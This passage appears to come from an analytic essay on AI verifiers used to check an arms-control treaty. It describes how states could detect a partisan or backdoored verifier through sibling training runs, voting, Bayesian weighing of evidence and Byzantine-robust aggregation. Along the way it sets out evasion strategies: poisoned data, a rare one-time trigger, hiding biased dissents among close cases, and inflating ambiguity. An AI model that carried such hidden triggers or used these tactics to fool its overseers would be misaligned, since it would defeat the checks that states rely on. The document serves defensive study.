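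Random selection becomes useful again if the states choose among training runs. They could train ten verifiers on the same agreed data, each with its own jointly drawn seed, then pick one at random to judge the year's files and examine the other nine in detail. If somebody tampered with a single run, the odds are the same as for the ten detectors, provided that the examination exposes the tampering. If somebody poisoned the data, all ten verifiers probably carry the backdoor, so what the examiners find in the nine is good evidence about the one in use.

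Taking apart the siblings instead of the working verifier also avoids giving A the working verifier's exact weights. With those weights, A's engineers could privately try thousands of versions of a repair log until they found one that cleared a guilty site. Radiation detectors are less vulnerable to this kind of attack. The siblings would probably share some of the working verifier's weaknesses but not all of them, so the states should keep the working copy sealed until they retire it.

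The other nine verifiers can also vote. If only the working verifier has a backdoor, it will disagree with them on the file that contains the trigger. Because all ten learned from the same data, a confident disagreement would have few innocent explanations. If the shared data was poisoned, however, all ten will agree and the vote won't reveal the backdoor.

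## Combining the evidence in one disputed case

Suppose investigators have run all the checks on the dispute over B's data centre. Replay reproduced the recorded verdict, so nobody swapped it. B's five models all agreed that the site was compliant, and B's verifier passed the known-answer cases. Over the year, however, the verifier's dissents were concentrated on B's own sites and mostly favoured B. A search for planted behaviour found nothing. None of these findings settles the dispute alone, but Bayes' rule can combine them.

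### Bayes' rule

The *likelihood* of a finding under an explanation is the probability of that finding if the explanation is true. Dividing a finding's likelihood under one explanation by its likelihood under another gives the *likelihood ratio*, and

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

If 60% of partisan verifiers and 5% of sound ones would show a year of dissents that favour the sponsor, the likelihood ratio is 12. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 that a verifier was partisan should move to 12 to 10. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to this reasoning for forensic work, explains that the final odds after one finding become the starting odds for the next, so the ratios of independent findings multiply.

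The explanations must be mutually exclusive, so "ambiguous" covers only close files judged by a sound verifier. If the verifier is partisan, the case counts as "partisan" whether or not the file was close.

### Three findings, three explanations

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example starts with an 80% chance that the file is ambiguous, a 17% chance that the verifier is faulty and a 3% chance that the verifier is partisan. The table begins with 10,000 disputes in those proportions and shows how many still match after each finding, with the likelihoods in brackets.

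| | Ambiguous | Faulty | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 8,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| B's committee is united | 1,600 (0.2) | 1,190 (0.7) | 270 (0.9) |
| B's verifier also passes the known-answer cases | 1,520 (0.95) | 238 (0.2) | 257 (0.95) |
| Its dissent also follows B's interest | 76 (0.05) | 24 (0.1) | 154 (0.6) |
| Share of the disputes that remain | 30% | 9% | 61% |

The known-answer cases rule out most faulty verifiers, but they can't distinguish an ambiguous file from a partisan verifier, because sound verifiers and careful partisan ones pass equally often. Most of the change in the estimates comes from the pattern of dissent, which raises the partisan share from 13% to 61%. The table omits the search for planted behaviour because it would miss a skilled builder's backdoor nearly as often as it would find nothing in a sound verifier, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

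The 61% is the probability that B's verifier is partisan, not that B broke the treaty, because a partisan verifier can clear a site that really was under repair.

### How much the starting odds matter

If the starting chance of a partisan verifier is 0.3% and the ambiguous share rises to 82.7% to keep the total at 100%, the same findings give 67% ambiguous, 20% faulty and 13% partisan. The next table keeps the starting faulty share at 17%.

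| Starting chance that the verifier is partisan | Chance after the three findings |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 3% | 61% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 95% |

There is no record of past treaties to show which row is right. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applied linked probabilities to nuclear arms control inspections, notes that data for setting such probabilities are hard to find. A's diplomats may well start at 30% and B's at 0.3%, and their estimates would still be far apart after they considered the evidence.

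The rule does limit what they can argue about. The three findings together favour "partisan" over "ambiguous" by

(0.9 / 0.2) × (0.95 / 0.95) × (0.6 / 0.05) = 4.5 × 1 × 12 = 54.

*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) points out that it is incoherent to hold starting odds, a likelihood ratio and final odds that don't fit together. A diplomat who accepts starting odds of 1 to 27 and a likelihood ratio of 54 must therefore accept final odds of 2 to 1. To reject that result, the diplomat must reject the starting odds or a particular likelihood.

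### Likelihoods and independence

Likelihoods are easier to measure than starting odds. A and B could each build sound, faulty and deliberately partisan verifiers, put them all through the checks and count the results. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls for methods that have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions. Estimates from small samples would be very uncertain, though. If none of 20 sound verifiers showed a year of dissents favouring its sponsor, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Using 14% instead of 5% in the worked case lowers the partisan share from 61% to 39%.

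Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the findings are independent given each explanation, but one cause can produce two of them. B's engineers may honestly read the treaty's repair exception more generously than A's, and that difference would both unite their committee and make its dissents favour B. The worked case includes this possibility under "ambiguous", where it counts as two unlikely coincidences. Giving it a separate row, with a 5% starting chance taken from "ambiguous" and likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, changes the result to 42% partisan, 33% honest difference in reading, 19% ambiguous and 6% faulty. Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the listed explanations, so leaving one out makes the others look more probable than they are.

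Sometimes the overlap is only partial. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. They are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues also told language models to count each source only once. When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases and ended up further from the correct probability. Treating B's five agreeing models as a single finding, as the worked case does, is therefore probably a little too cautious, but treating them as five independent findings would be much worse.

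### A builder who hides among the hard cases

The hardest objection is that a careful builder would never leave the pattern that contributed most to this calculation, because the builder's verifier would dissent only on files where honest models also disagree.

This disguise limits what the builder can gain. Suppose honest verifiers would split on 8 of B's 80 files. A dissent on any of the other 72 would stand out, so the builder can't tamper with those verdicts. An honest verifier would clear about half of the 8 close files anyway, so at most four verdicts change. These matter only when B's verifier has the deciding vote. If the other two verifiers are each equally likely to go either way, they split on four of the eight files on average. A partisan verifier would clear all four, while an honest one would clear two, so the builder gains two clearances a year. If half of the close files conceal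 real violations, one of those two clearances lets a violation through.

The builder can't safely take even that much, because an honest verifier would clear all eight files only 0.4% of the time. It would clear six or more by luck 14% of the time, so a builder that stops at six is fairly safe for the year, but its gain falls to about one clearance.

Researchers have studied a similar limit in machine learning that spreads one training run over many computers, some of which may send false results. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use this condition for a rule that combines the results:

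(distance of the combined result from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared spread of the honest results).

With b dishonest computers out of n, κ cannot be smaller than b / (n − 2b), which is 1 for one dishonest verifier among three. Taking the median of the three probabilities reaches this minimum. If the honest verifiers return 0.6 and 0.4, a partisan one can pull the median no lower than 0.4, which is one spread (0.1) below their average. If they return 0.92 and 0.88, it can pull the median no lower than 0.88, and the verdict stands. A partisan verifier can therefore change the verdict only on files that the honest verifiers already dispute.

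*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that an attacker who hides small distortions in the honest noise can do lasting damage to any method that keeps no record of who sent what in earlier rounds. Averaging each participant's record over time exposes the attacker. In the treaty, an honest verifier would clear at least six of eight close files 14% of the time, at least 12 of 16 over two years only 4% of the time, and at least 30 of 40 over five years about 0.1% of the time. The proof requires the same participants to be dishonest throughout, so each sponsor should have a single record across all versions of its model. Otherwise B could start afresh with every new version.

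Even a long record may not expose a partisan verifier. Ruan and colleagues found that averaging over time removes error from random noise, but not error from lasting differences between honest participants. They proved that the second kind is unavoidable for the training methods they studied. So if honest verifiers trained on B's sites always read repair logs generously, a partisan verifier that reads them the same way could go undetected for decades.

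### Where the bound fails

A builder that hides a single rare trigger in its verifier doesn't need to limit itself to the disputed files. It can use the trigger once, on a file that honest verifiers would all call a violation. The dissent would be conspicuous, but the year's record would show no pattern. If the worked case had found no pattern, with likelihoods of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the partisan share would have been 6% instead of 61%. The other two verifiers would still outvote the dissent, unless the joint team tuned its verifier from a model that B supplied and the same trigger works on both. The bound would not hold in that case, because it requires an honest majority.

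The bound does not cover errors that the verifiers share. If all three misread liquid-cooled sites in the same way, B can put its forbidden training run at one of those sites, and the verifiers may still all agree.

B can also make the evidence ambiguous on purpose, which increases the number of disputed files. For example, in February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by *decoupling*, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, according to which a cavity in salt once cut the measured size of a blast by a factor of 70. In rock like that at China's former test site, the expected factor is 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne test might look like one of 8 to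 15 tonnes.

The international monitoring network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) can currently identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026), but on that day it recorded two far smaller events 12 seconds apart. Satellite images did not help either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test, but notes that if the accusation is true, China would have gone to great lengths to hide any signs. That finding is about equally likely whether China held no test or carefully hid one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

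Natural noise can also mask an explosion. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) describes a detector that finds a 1.7-tonne buried explosion 97% of the time, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake occurs within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the blast.

B could easily create more room for dispute by leaving some machines running during every repair, so that middling power readings became normal at its sites. If honest verifiers then split on 24 of B's files instead of 8, a partisan verifier would have three times as much room to favor its side. A and B would notice the increase, but it wouldn't prove intent, since running machines through a repair may be good engineering. Better evidence would reduce that room again. For example, the United States set off chemical explosives underground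 on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026).

### Which findings fit which explanation

The table applies only if replay has reproduced the verdict.

| Finding | Ambiguous file | Faulty verifier | Partisan verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's committee splits on the file | Likely | Possible | Possible, if B included strict models as cover |
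| B's committee is united against A's | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Outside experts split on the file | Likely | Possible | Likely, if the builder is careful |
| Known-answer mistakes bunch by type or date and hurt both states | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Dissents gather on B's sites and favour B | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless B's sites are of an unusual type | Likely, except with a rare trigger |
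| The verdict changes with the owner's name | Unlikely | Possible, from lopsided training data | Possible |
| An irrelevant phrase flips verdicts on known-answer cases | Unlikely | Possible, as a natural weak spot | Possible, though a search may miss it |

### Wording the confidence

Under UK government guidance on forensic science, experts weigh their findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions and usually express the result as a likelihood ratio. With three explanations, the report should give a ratio for each pair. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) shows that a ratio against several alternatives combined depends on how probable the reader thought each one was beforehand. This applies to a ratio for "partisan" against "anything else", though it would be simpler to report. For example, passing the known-answer cases favours "partisan" over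 the rest by a factor of 1.2 if most of the remaining probability is on ambiguity, and by 2.7 if 80% of it is on faults.

Words for probability can mislead here. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which American intelligence analysts follow, sorts probabilities into seven bands, including "likely" (55–80%) and "very unlikely" (5–20%). In the worked case, the same evidence would make a partisan verifier "likely" for a reader who started at 3% and "very unlikely" for one who started at 0.3%. The report should therefore print the numbers and the starting odds next to any such word.

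ODNI also forbids analysts to put the probability of an event in the same sentence as their level of confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. Research from the National Intelligence University found that assessments mixing the two confused senior officials.

The dispute over the alleged Chinese test shows how differently experts can word their conclusions about the same signal. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the pattern of waves could fit an explosion. But Liang reports that it also said earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one good station records them. It concluded that it could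 neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Yeaw gave a final probability, while NORSAR described how well each explanation predicted the signal, which is the part a technical team is equipped to judge.

The CTBTO reported what its network had recorded, gave the network's threshold and limited its conclusion to what could be learned "with this data alone". The OPCW (2020) took a similar approach in its report on three chemical attacks at Ltamenah in Syria in 2017. It stated its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", and concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attacks. It also said it could not establish the specific chain of command, and it left the question of Syria's compliance to its governing bodies and the United Nations.

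With the invented numbers, a report on B's data centre might read:

The declared model produced the verdict. The other findings are about 54 times as probable if B's verifier is partisan as if it is sound and the file is a close call, and about 37 times as probable as if it is faulty. A reader who initially put the probability of a partisan verifier at 3% should now put it at about 61%, and one who started at 0.3% should now be at about 13%. The team has low confidence in these figures, because they are based on tests of only 20 sound verifiers and on the assumption that the findings are independent. The tests would probably miss a trigger used only once. If inspectors confirmed that pumps at B's sites run during repairs, the estimated probability of a partisan verifier would fall. The team makes no finding on whether B complied with the treaty.
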